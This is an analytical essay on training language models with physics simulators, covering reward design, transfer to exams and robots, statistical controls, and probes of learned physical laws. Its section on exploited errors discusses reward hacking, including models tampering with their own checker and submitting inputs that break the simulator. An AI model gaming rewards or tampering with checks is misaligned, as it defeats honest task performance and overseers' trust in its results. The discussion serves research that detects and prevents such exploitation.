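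The good agreement with DFT also depends on the potential. *CrystalGym* (Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier crystal generators for which the potential M3GNet rated 50% of the output stable and DFT only 11%. Such a gap can appear without a model exploiting the potential's errors. The paper argues for using DFT as the reward and introduces a training environment that does so, but DFT is so slow that the experiments were limited to small cubic crystals of four to eight atoms. None of the learning algorithms tested solved all of the environment's tasks. A fast potential with guards and occasional DFT checks currently looks more practical, as long as the checks include the kinds of crystal that training has made more common.

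### When an error gets exploited

A simplified model of training shows which errors to worry about. Suppose a model solves problems either honestly, earning the reward with probability $h$, or with a trick that earns it with probability $e$. If each step raises the log-probability of a method in proportion to its advantage, the odds of using the trick after $k$ steps are

$$\text{odds}_k = \text{odds}_0 \cdot e^{\,\eta k (e-h)},$$

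where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning (and the $e$ at the base of the power is the usual constant 2.718, not the trick's success rate). The trick takes over only if the model can reach it, so that the starting odds aren't zero, if it pays, and if it pays more than honest work.

Whether a model exploits a flaw in its reward depends on what the model can produce, so a reward that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. The planted reward for "python" had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because that model never wrote the word during training. In the crystal work, another published generator used a fixed component to turn its internal code into atoms. It therefore rarely produced pure elements, and its reward needed no guard against them. When Prakash and colleagues used that reward with their own generator, which chooses elements directly, up to 7.5% of the successes were pure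 elements.

A trick that is rare at first can still become common during training. By the formula, a trick that starts at odds of one in 10,000 needs only a third more steps to reach even odds than one that starts at one in 1,000. A generator trained on a larger database had no pure elements among its successes in 1,000 samples before reinforcement learning with the faulty reward, and 104 afterward. But a trick must appear at least once to be reinforced. Egashira and colleagues' models produced 128,000 answers in training, so a trick that a model would use once in a million attempts had about a 12% chance of appearing. Longer training and larger models raise that chance.

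The builder decides whether a trick is rewarded, and can tighten a tolerance, cap a score or remove a question, as Sim2Reason's shortcut filter does. Zhang's weak tests did reward wrong programs, but those programs had no common pattern, so the model couldn't raise its success rate by aiming for them. A simulator with a wrong friction law is easier to exploit than one with a jittery collision routine, because the friction error follows a rule that a model can learn.

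As a model improves, exploiting an error gains it less reward relative to solving questions honestly. When "python" earned a wrong answer the reward only half of the time, the models didn't exploit it, and they learned almost as well as with a clean checker. At 80%, Qwen3 began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. The likely explanation is that honest accuracy rose above the trick's success rate before the trick became a habit. On hard questions, honest accuracy rises too slowly for this to happen. Gupta and Joshi report that models that can tamper with their own checker do so most readily when legitimate reward is scarce. A small model that solves 5% of its simulated questions honestly will favor any shortcut that works on 10%, so starting with easier questions helps prevent exploits as well as speeding up learning.

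These conditions make most question-and-answer training on simulators fairly safe from exploitation, though not necessarily from copying the simulator's errors, because the builder fixes the scene and the model can only submit a number. The risk rises sharply when the model chooses something that the simulator then runs, such as a crystal, a molecule or a robot's movement. Reverse questions, which ask for an input that produces a given result, can unintentionally create the same risk. If the checker reruns the scene with the model's answer, the model can submit a mass or an angle at which the engine breaks down and happens to output the required speed. The checker should therefore accept only values within the simulator's tested range, and rerun a sample of the accepted ones with a shorter time step or a different engine.

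## Measuring whether the training transfers

Developers usually claim success when a model trained in a simulator scores higher on a test from outside it. They call this sim-to-real transfer. In robotics, "real" refers to physical objects, but for language models it nearly always refers to exam questions, which are idealised problems written by people. A model can do better on exams without learning anything about how real objects behave, and exam scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with physics.

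### The Sim2Reason scores

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct and the newer Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Each Qwen2.5 model trained for 200 steps of 32 simulated questions, about 6,400 in all. The researchers stopped training Qwen3-30B after 100 steps to save computing power, because its answers are roughly five times as long. Before and after training, each model answered new simulated questions, 512 mechanics problems from H. C. Verma's textbook *Concepts of Physics*, and 77 mechanics problems set between 1967 and 2025 for the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The language model GPT-4o described the diagrams in words.

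| Model | Simulated numeric questions | Textbook | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8% → 12.5% | 31.9% → 39.5% | 5.7% → 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% → 16.3% | 44.5% → 46.3% | 10.7% → 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0% → 17.0% | 49.3% → 51.7% | 16.1% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9% → 21.9% | 50.6% → 53.9% | 19.8% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8% → 17.4% | 53.9% → 59.0% | 35.6% → 40.0% |

Every model improved on both exams. The Olympiad gains range from 4.3 to 7.5 points, somewhat less than the "5-10 percentage points" given in the *Sim2Reason* abstract and on its ICML conference page.

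The 32B model improved on all five additional tests. Its biggest gain, from 34.4% to 52.3%, was on the mechanics questions in JEEBench, which come from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. It rose from 39.4% to 43.1% on PHYSICS, a set of textbook problems, and from 41.4% to 44.5% on OlympiadBench. It also did slightly better on two mathematics tests.

These are results for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 32B model's Olympiad score by 3.9 points, to 15.9%.

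### What 77 problems can show

If a model solves a fraction $p$ of $n$ problems, its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 4.6 points for a score near 20% on 77 problems. The 32B model's gain of 5.4 points amounts to about four problems, and the loss from supervised fine-tuning to three.

Subtracting two such scores as if they came from different sets of problems would give the gain a standard error of 6.7 points, which is larger than the gain. That is too pessimistic, because both models answered the same 77 problems. If the set happens to be hard, both scores fall, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by comparing the models problem by problem. Let $b$ be the number of problems that only the trained model solves and $c$ the number that only the untrained one solves. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its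 standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the untrained model solves 15 problems and the trained one solves 19. If the trained model solves the same 15 plus four more, the standard error of the gain is 2.5 points. If it solves 12 new problems but fails eight that the untrained model solved, the standard error is 5.8 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires problem-by-problem results. Even the first case isn't conclusive, because four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

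The published scores are a little more precise than this, because each model seems to have answered each problem eight times. Scores of 5.68%, 13.15%, 16.07% and 20.45% match 35, 81, 99 and 126 correct answers out of 616, which is 77 × 8. Repeated answers reduce the effect of chance on a model's score for each problem, but not the effect of which problems were chosen for the set. If half of the variance comes from differences between problems, the standard error near 20% falls from 4.6 to 3.4 points.

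Results also vary between training runs, and adding test questions doesn't reduce that variation. In a version of the results that predates the ICML paper, the 7B model's textbook score fell by 2.4 points after training, and its Olympiad score rose by 1.3 points to 12.0%, compared with 15.1% in the ICML paper. The earlier version also included a 72B model, which gained 5.3 points on the Olympiad problems and lost 3.9 on the textbook, but the ICML paper omits it. The method may have changed between versions, but the two 7B results give a rough idea of how much two attempts at the same experiment can differ.

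Still, noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. All six models gained on the Olympiad problems in every published version, and in the latest version five of them also gained on a textbook set nearly seven times larger. The gains aren't independent, since the models share their test problems and come from closely related families. But the training probably raised exam scores by a few points, though the finer comparisons are much less certain.

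### Compared with what?

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared their models with three that other groups had trained on problems written by people. DAPO-32B and LIMO-32B trained on mathematics, and Prime P1 on more than 5,000 physics problems from olympiads and textbooks. They also varied the training of their own 3B model. Comparisons are only fair between models that started from the same point, so the table groups them that way:

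| Starting model | Further training | Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 5.7% |
| | Simulated, reverse questions | 5.8% |
| | Simulated, numeric, no shortcut filter | 7.1% |
| | Simulated, symbolic questions | 7.5% |
| | 17,000 maths problems | 10.0% |
| | Maths and simulated questions together | 10.4% |
| | Simulated, numeric, filtered | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 19.8% |
| | Maths (DAPO-32B) | 24.7% |
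| | Simulated, numeric, filtered | 25.2% |
| | Maths (LIMO-32B) | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 35.6% |
| | Physics written by people (Prime P1) | 38.6% |
| | Simulated, numeric, filtered | 40.0% |

The lead over Prime P1 is 1.4 points, or about one problem, so it is best treated as a tie. That is still a good result for data that needed no human-written answers.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also compare their 40.0% with the scores of DAPO-32B and LIMO-32B, two models trained on mathematics. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B, which scored nearly 16 points lower than Qwen3-30B before any of this training. After training on simulated physics instead, Qwen2.5-32B scored 25.2%, between the two. At that size, there is no sign that the physics in the questions mattered. A model might gain just as much from any practice at long, careful calculation with checkable answers.

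The physics may account for more of the gain in the 3B results. Training on mathematics alone raised the score by 4.3 points, compared with 7.5 for simulated physics, so over half of the gain may be general skill. The difference is about two and a half problems. Three of the simulated variants also barely changed the score, though they should have raised it if reinforcement learning alone were enough.

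The most striking result is the effect of the shortcut filter, which removes only about 15% of the questions. The 3B model gained 1.5 points without the filter and 7.5 with it. One reason could be that training discards questions the model always gets wrong. Suppose the untrained model succeeds 40% of the time on questions with a shortcut and 3% of the time on the rest. In groups of eight answers, 98% of the shortcut questions would get a mixture of right and wrong answers, and so be usable, but only 22% of the others would. Shortcut questions would then make up about 45% of the questions the model learns from, up from 15%. This explanation is only a guess. The experiment was also run once per setting, on the smallest model, and the two scores differ by 37 answers out of 616. It should be repeated before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

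### A correlation between two kinds of question

Models' accuracy on simulated questions and on Olympiad problems had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean both tests ranked the models in the same order. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest using the simulator as an inexpensive benchmark, which is reasonable for models that have never trained on it. However, the correlation is weak evidence of transfer, because a more capable model will tend to do better on both kinds of question whether or not it has trained on simulator data.

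A useful test of transfer is whether models that improve more on simulated tasks also improve more on the Olympiad. Prabhudesai and colleagues wrote on their project page that they do, but their results don't support this. Across the five models in the ICML paper, the rank correlation between gains on simulated numeric questions and gains on the Olympiad is about 0.08. The 32B model gained 13.0 points on the simulated questions and 5.4 on the Olympiad, while the 3B model gained 7.7 and 7.5. Five models are too few to rule out a relationship, but there is no evidence for one.

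Training also makes the simulator a poor test of a model's reasoning. After training, the 3B model scored 12.5% on simulated questions, compared with 8.9% for the untrained 32B model, but on the Olympiad problems it scored 13.2%, compared with 19.8% for the larger model. Some of what a model learns from simulated questions evidently helps only with questions of that kind.

### Gains from rewards that mean nothing

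In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining. A random reward is as likely to favour a wrong answer as a right one, so on average it doesn't push the model towards correct reasoning, and researchers still disagree about where the gain came from.

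One explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems and their answers were already in the pretraining text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this by showing models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test newer than the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

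They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems the model could not have memorised, and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without any reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the network for memorized answers. They copied the activity of single layers from the model trained on spurious rewards into the original model and measured how many of the newly correct answers this reproduced. The results suggest that the model retrieves stored answers in layers 18 to 20. Raising or lowering the activity of certain neurons there strengthened or weakened the effect of contamination. They found nothing similar when they ran the same tests on a Llama model.

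Format can also account for part of the gain. A model not trained for conversation may do badly when a test puts chat markers around each problem. Wu and colleagues found that these markers sharply lowered the scores of the Qwen base models, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the performance it already had without them. Yan and colleagues saw a small improvement on the same LiveMathBench questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and attributed it to format. Scores can also depend on how a program extracts the final answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which this step alone changed scores on the MATH test by up to 10 points.

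Another possible explanation for the gains from random rewards is clipping, which limits how much one training step can change the model. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Shao and colleagues argued that this favours whatever the model already tends to write, which for a mathematics model may be sound reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived limits on the effect and concluded that clipping makes a model more certain of its answers without teaching it anything. They also found gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, so they doubt that contamination fully explains the gains. They cite a rebuttal by Oertell and colleagues, who traced the gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse.

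Contamination seems the best explanation for Qwen2.5-Math's gains on MATH-500, because the model can recite so much of the test. Chen and colleagues also worked mostly with MATH-500, so their results show that other models can improve on that test, but not that random rewards teach a skill that carries over to new problems.

### Which simulator results are at risk

Memorization can't explain higher scores on newly generated simulated questions, because those questions didn't exist when the model was pretrained. The 32B model therefore learned something when its score rose from 8.9% to 21.9%, though that learning took place inside the simulator. Contamination is also unlikely to explain the differences between the 3B runs, which shared a starting model, a test and a training method. Noise is a bigger concern when comparing those runs.

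Before-and-after gains on public exams are weaker evidence, especially on MATH-500. The 32B model's rise there from 78.4% to 82.8% shows very little, because the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21.2% of the problems word for word from their first 60%, which suggests that its training data included them. The gain on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, is four more correct answers out of 240.

The Olympiad gains fall somewhere in between. Official solutions have been public for decades, and training might make a model better at recalling them. But Prabhudesai and colleagues used Instruct models, which are already trained to answer in a chat format, and Wu and colleagues found that the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math gained only marginally from the same procedures. Giving the models the first part of each of the 77 problems and checking whether they can complete the rest would take a few minutes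 and settle much of the question.

The gain on JEEBench, by contrast, looks too large. The 32B model improved by 17.9 points on it but by only 3.1 to 5.4 points on the other physics exams. If 100 of the benchmark's 515 questions were suitable mechanics questions, the unpaired standard error would be about 7 points, so luck is an unlikely cause. The question format is a more likely one, because many JEE questions are multiple choice. In one published example, a small mass hits a pivoted bar, and the untrained model correctly calculates a speed of 4.30 m/s but picks the option that reads 5.00 m/s. The trained model picks the right option, but its published working contains the step $5 - 1.33 \times 5.0 \approx 4.30$, which actually gives −1.65. The mass bounces back at 4.30 m/s, and the bar turns at 7.0 radians per second, not 5.0. A grader that checks only the chosen option would count this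 as an improvement in physics.

The other worked examples are more encouraging. In a 2005 Olympiad problem, a satellite's engine fires towards the Earth by mistake, and the task is to find the smallest push that would let the satellite escape. The untrained model subtracts the push from the orbital speed, although the two are at right angles. The trained model combines them correctly as $\sqrt{v_0^2+\Delta v^2}$ and finds that the push must equal the orbital speed. In another problem, about a rocket leaving a planet near a star, the number of correct attempts rose from zero to four out of eight. However, the researchers chose these examples, and several others show only better arithmetic, which training on mathematics would presumably improve too.

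Two experiments would have separated these explanations, one repeating the training with random rewards and the other repeating it with answers from deliberately wrong physics. The paper and its appendices contain neither. If either raised the Olympiad score by five points, the simulator's physics couldn't be the reason for the gain.

*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) did include a control of this kind, for questions about images. The study trained Gemma 4 and Molmo 2 with different rewards, and one that rewarded only the right format helped little. Most of the gain in accuracy came from rewards based on outside information, such as the correct answer. The result is useful because neither model is from the Qwen family, but the study didn't test simulator-generated data.

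### The fidelity probe

*Synthetic Physics as Supervision* comes closer to the missing experiment. After supervised fine-tuning on simulated scenes, it tested its model on PhysBench, a set of image and video questions about object properties, object relationships, scenes and motion. Accuracy on 9,786 questions rose from 40.7% to 47.6%. With that many questions, the standard error of each score is half a point, so the gain is much larger than sampling error.

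The improvement was also uneven. The model improved on 27 of 39 subtasks, and by 20 points on questions about scenes. Adding reinforcement learning with rewards from the simulator left the total score nearly unchanged, at 7.0 points above where it started, but helped with one kind of question about relationships that the training hadn't covered. On a separate set of school physics questions, the model did not get significantly worse.

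In the fidelity probe, better simulated physics went with larger gains at both stages of training. Sim2Reason lacks this kind of evidence. Contamination and format would raise the score just as much with bad physics, so neither can easily explain a gain that changes with the physics. The strength of this evidence depends on what else changed along with the quality. A scene with poor physics may also look odd, or give answers that contradict the picture, and a model might learn less from it for those reasons. The cleanest test would keep the images and wording fixed and change only the law that produces the answer.

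### From exams to real objects

Even a perfect exam score would not show that the training transfers to laboratory experiments. A simulator that shares the exam's idealisations can prepare a model for the exam even if the simulator predicts experiments badly.

Tests on photographs are a step towards measuring transfer, because the correct answers come from the real world rather than the simulator. In *Physics Context Builders*, Balazadeh and Ataei (2024) fine-tuned small models on simulated scenes to write physical descriptions, which larger models then used to answer questions. Average accuracy on complex tasks rose by up to 13.8%. One test asks whether a tower of blocks is stable, and the small models trained on simulated towers also worked on pictures of real ones. A yes-or-no question about stability is a lenient test, though, because a simulator with friction 20% off would still get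 most towers right.

The best evidence from physical trials is about robots. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B entirely in simulation. In each round the model looks at camera images, reasons in words and writes down where the robot's gripper should go next, and ordinary control software moves the arm there. The reward is 1 if the simulator reports that the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Training raised the model's success rate from 1.6% to 74.4% of episodes on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a one-armed robot. The researchers then trained it on two tasks for a two-armed robot in another simulator, RoboDojo.

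Next they tested the model on a real two-armed robot, a type it had never controlled. It tried twice to pick up each of ten objects, and ten times to push three blocks into line with a set square. It succeeded in 18 of the 30 trials, and the untrained model in none. With so few trials, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 42% to 75% for the trained model and 0% to 11% for the untrained one. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

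Contamination can't explain the result, since no text on the internet describes where the blocks were on that table. Format might explain a little, because the model has to write its commands in a fixed form and an untrained model may do that badly. A third model, trained only on LIBERO, had learned the form of the commands but had practised neither of the two real tasks, and it succeeded in seven trials. The remaining 11 successes came with the RoboDojo training.

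The final model had practised both real tasks in simulation, so the trials show transfer to a new robot and to real objects, but only the seven successes also show transfer to new tasks. The model did worse in the real trials than in the simulator, where it managed 71% of the pick-ups and 79% of the alignments. At those rates it should have succeeded in about 22 of the 30 real trials, so the drop to 18 is modest and could be partly luck.

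In the robot trials, the model sees where the gripper ended up after each move and can correct its position, so a simulator error of a centimetre has a limited effect. A model that answers a question in one step can't correct its errors this way. The robot trials are therefore good evidence that reasoning models can learn to act from simulation, but weak evidence that they can learn to predict measurements from it. None of the language-model studies here tested numerical predictions against laboratory data.

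### Controls for a transfer claim

A convincing claim that a simulator taught a model physics needs most of the following:

1. Run the same training with random rewards, and again with a reward for format alone. Whatever these runs gain is not physics.
2. Run it with the same questions and answers from wrong physics, or with several grades of physical quality, as in the fidelity probe. Gains that come from the physics should shrink or turn into losses.
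3. Train the same starting model on an equal number of mathematics problems, with equal effort spent on tuning. This measures how much comes from general practice at calculation.
4. Give the untrained model its best chance. Try several prompts, with and without chat markers, use a reliable program to extract the answers, and allow as many tokens as the trained model uses. The last point matters because Qwen3-30B's answers grew longer as its accuracy on simulated questions rose.
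5. Check the test for contamination by showing the untrained model partial problems, and include problems written after its pretraining ended. Use at least two model families, as Wu and colleagues recommend.
6. Repeat the training several times and publish every run. If one run varies by $s$ points, the average of $k$ runs still varies by $s/\sqrt{k}$, however long the test is. Choose when to stop training on separate questions, never on the test itself.
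7. Use enough problems and compare them in pairs. If training changes the result on a fraction $D$ of problems, a test needs about $7.8\,D/\delta^2$ of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. With $D$ at 15%, a 5-point gain needs about 470 problems and a 1.4-point gain about 6,000.
8. Check that other abilities have survived. Tang and colleagues compared their robot model with its starting point on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision, question by question. The average change was −0.15 points, and every 95% interval included zero.
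9. If the claim is about the physical world, test against measurements that played no part in building or calibrating the simulator.

Some of this is already normal practice elsewhere. *Physics-R1* (2026), which trained on olympiad problems written by people, reports three training runs and a test of 500 held-out problems, nearly all from sources outside the training set. Detecting a gain like Sim2Reason's takes about that many problems.

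The extra training runs are the expensive part, but they don't all have to use the largest model. Sim2Reason's 3B model showed the largest Olympiad gain and is the cheapest to train, so it would be the natural choice for testing random rewards and wrong physics. A negative result there wouldn't show that the same is true of larger models, which know more physics to begin with and gained no more from simulated questions than from mathematics. For larger models, it would be more useful to repeat the comparison with mathematics on a test several times longer than 77 problems.

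## Testing whether the model learned the underlying law

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and his rules predicted their positions very well. But nobody could use those rules to calculate how hard the Sun pulls on a planet, or how a rocket would move. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation can be used to calculate both, and it also explains the ellipses. A model trained on a simulator's output might likewise learn either the patterns in the output or the law that produced them. Testing it on more questions like the ones it was trained on can't show which it learned, because both give the right answers.

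### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by simulating ten million solar systems under Newton's law of gravitation. Each system had up to ten planets, and they recorded 1,000 observations of each system. They divided every coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters, which started from random values, and was trained only on orbits.

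The model predicted very well on solar systems it had never seen. Its mean squared error 100 steps ahead was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output forces. For the eight planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's forces at the other points were poor. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on the points most similar to the training ones. They gave its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is

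$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star and $r$ is the distance between them. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The double cosine varies only between 0.54 and 1, while distance alone changes the true force nearly 20,000-fold across the simulated range of orbits.

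The network probably doesn't compute any of these formulas. A symbolic regression program always returns its best short fit, and if the predictions have no simple pattern, the fit will be nonsense that changes from sample to sample. The formulas do show that the predictions didn't follow an inverse-square law. The training examples didn't cause this failure, because a very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same examples in all five samples.

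### The inductive bias probe

A few examples always fit many possible rules, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to pick. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned a law should favour rules that depend on the same quantities as the law. These quantities make up the state, which for an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

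Their inductive bias probe invents a small task whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tunes a copy of the model on it, and records the copy's answers to other inputs. It repeats this with many invented tasks. When there is a finite number of states and each answer is 0 or 1, two measures summarise the results:

$$R = P\big[\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{same state}\big], \qquad D = 1 - P\big[\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{different states}\big].$$

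Here $\hat m(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's answer to input $x$, and the probabilities are taken over many tasks and pairs of inputs. $R$ measures whether the model treats equal states alike, and $D$ measures whether it distinguishes different states.

A row of four squares makes a small example. A counter starts on square 1, and the moves are R (right), L (left) and S (stay). The sequences "R" and "RRL" both end on square 2, so they have the same state. Each invented task gives every square a random label, 0 or 1. The model sees a few labelled sequences and has to label the rest. Four imaginary learners would give two sequences the same label this often:

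| Learner | Sequences ending on the same square | Sequences ending on different squares |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the square | 100% | 50% |
| Labels each sequence at random | 50% | 50% |
| Gives every sequence the same label | 100% | 100% |
| Confuses squares 2 and 3 | 100% | 58% |

Random labels on two different squares agree half the time, so the first learner gets 50%. The learner that confuses two squares always gives that pair matching labels, and its labels match half the time on each of the other five pairs, which averages 58%. $R$ alone would give a perfect score to the learner that never changes its answer, so the probe needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the model's answers carry no information about the state.

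In this test on a row of five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, although its predicted moves were nearly always legal. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't improved either score.

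On squares 2 and 3 of the small example, every move is legal, so a model that only has to name a legal next move can treat them as the same square. The trained networks similarly confused two Othello boards more often when both allowed the same moves. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers compared the network with a learner that received the true state. After fine-tuning on 100 invented tasks of 100 examples each, the network often gave different answers for nearly identical states.

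A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful. When predicting which player had more tiles on the Othello board, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The probe tests only whether the network relies on the state by default when it has very little data.

### Were the positions badly encoded?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to dividing the coordinates into bins. Each bin starts with a random code, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,501 lies next to bin 3,502. To test how well the original network had learned this, they fitted a linear readout, a weighted sum of the frozen network's internal numbers, to the known coordinates. The readout recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four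 blurred clumps. A network needs an accurate distance to compute an inverse-square force.

In small experiments with a single oscillating coordinate, the shortfall followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Feeding in raw coordinates avoided the problem, but small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. At every training set size, the network trained with the right amount of noise beat the networks that used bins.

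It still learned Kepler's patterns and not Newton's law. When the network could see the past 100 positions, a linear readout recovered the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could see only two positions, the figures were about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The equation of motion suggests why. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

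The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration due to gravity. Given only two positions, the network has to compute something equivalent to that acceleration, but given 100, it can fit an ellipse and follow it.

This explains one failure convincingly, but the fix is weaker than it looks. Limiting the network to two positions builds in the fact that the next position depends only on the last two, which is a good part of what the network had to discover. Every orbit in this experiment also had the same star, so the pull depended only on where the planet was. Vafa and colleagues used stars ranging from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. If the star's mass is unknown, two positions can't determine the third, because the same pair fits both a light star and a heavy one. The network would therefore need at least one more position on their data.

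The Keplerian network made the better long-range predictions, although its force was less precise. If training on simulated trajectories rewarded only predictive accuracy, it would therefore favour this network.

### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the measurement. Fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result afterwards may say little about what was there before. They repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size and compared fine-tuning with a linear readout of the force from the frozen network. The 50 test sets had conditions outside the training range:

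| Method | Average error in the force | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the frozen network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Linear readout of the raw input | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The raw-input row is the control, and it shows that the readout couldn't have produced the force without the network. A formula fitted to the readout contained a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term that depended on the distance and one mass.

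They traced the damage to narrow fine-tuning data. The star's mass varied during the original training but was exactly 1 in every fine-tuning example. After fine-tuning, the network's internal signals for speed and distance had weakened, while the signal for mass remained.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned a law that it hasn't. In a simulated supernova that the networks had failed to learn, the readout was off by about 140%, which correctly reflected the failure. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, but only because the network learned the answer from the new examples.

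In a simulated turbulent gas, the formula for internal energy came out as $1.48P$, where $P$ is the pressure, close to the correct $1.5P$. In a simulated giant star, it came out as $1.45P + 0.42\rho v_r^2$, where $\rho$ is the density and $v_r$ is the radial speed. Internò and colleagues accept the extra term as a correction for kinetic energy because its units match, but internal energy excludes the energy of bulk motion by definition. The term looks more like a quantity that happens to vary with the missing part of the internal energy.

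### What remains of the original claim

The two replies disagree about the cause, but their numbers are close. A correlation of 0.91 means that the readout captures about 83% of the variation in the force, and the 100-position network of Liu and colleagues reached about 90%, so both networks contain a rough version of the force. Neither result shows that the network uses it to predict orbits, because a readout can recover a quantity that the network doesn't use. Vafa and colleagues had raised this objection to readouts in their paper and tested behaviour instead for that reason.

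The narrow-data explanation fits the solar-system test, which has only one star, but not the larger experiment. There, the star's mass varied as much as in the original training, and the force laws were still nonsense.

So the network may still have contained some of Newton's physics, but accurate prediction didn't lead it to apply that physics to a new task after ordinary fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues found the same failure when they fine-tuned their network. This matters in practice because developers usually adapt models by fine-tuning.

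### Tables and fluids

Two 2026 studies of larger pretrained models had mixed results. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested four models that fill in missing table entries, using tables generated from 316 physics equations. Within the range of the examples, the models beat six conventional methods, even after the researchers tuned those methods. Outside that range, the models and the conventional methods all did badly. Given 200 exact points from a damped oscillation, all four models predicted curves that stopped oscillating and flattened out soon after the data ended.

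The models' uncertainty intervals were also too wide when the data had no noise. Intervals meant to contain 80% of the true values contained nearly 100%, because the models' errors shrank faster than their intervals. The models also didn't appear to use physical units, which can reduce the number of variables in a problem, as $gt/v_t$ does for the falling ball. None of the four models had trained on a physical law, so these results reflect general training on tables. They can't rule out that training on simulated physics would do better, and Tenachi and colleagues propose testing this.

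Walrus was trained to imitate simulations of fluids and other continuous materials. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald broke the activity in one of its layers into more than 20,000 features and studied those that mattered in shear flow, where neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. Some features played similar roles across several versions of the flow, but only intermittently, and they didn't match the parts physicists usually divide such a flow into. Walrus also made some structures too diffuse and others too concentrated, and the researchers linked part of this to changes in which features were active. They looked at a single layer with a method that has known limitations, so the network may represent the physics more clearly elsewhere.

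### Models that already know Newton's laws

Unlike the orbit network, a language model has read Newton's law in thousands of textbooks and can write it down before it sees any simulator-generated data. Tests should therefore measure whether the model applies the law when a question calls for it, and whether simulator training made that more or less likely, rather than whether the training made it discover the law.

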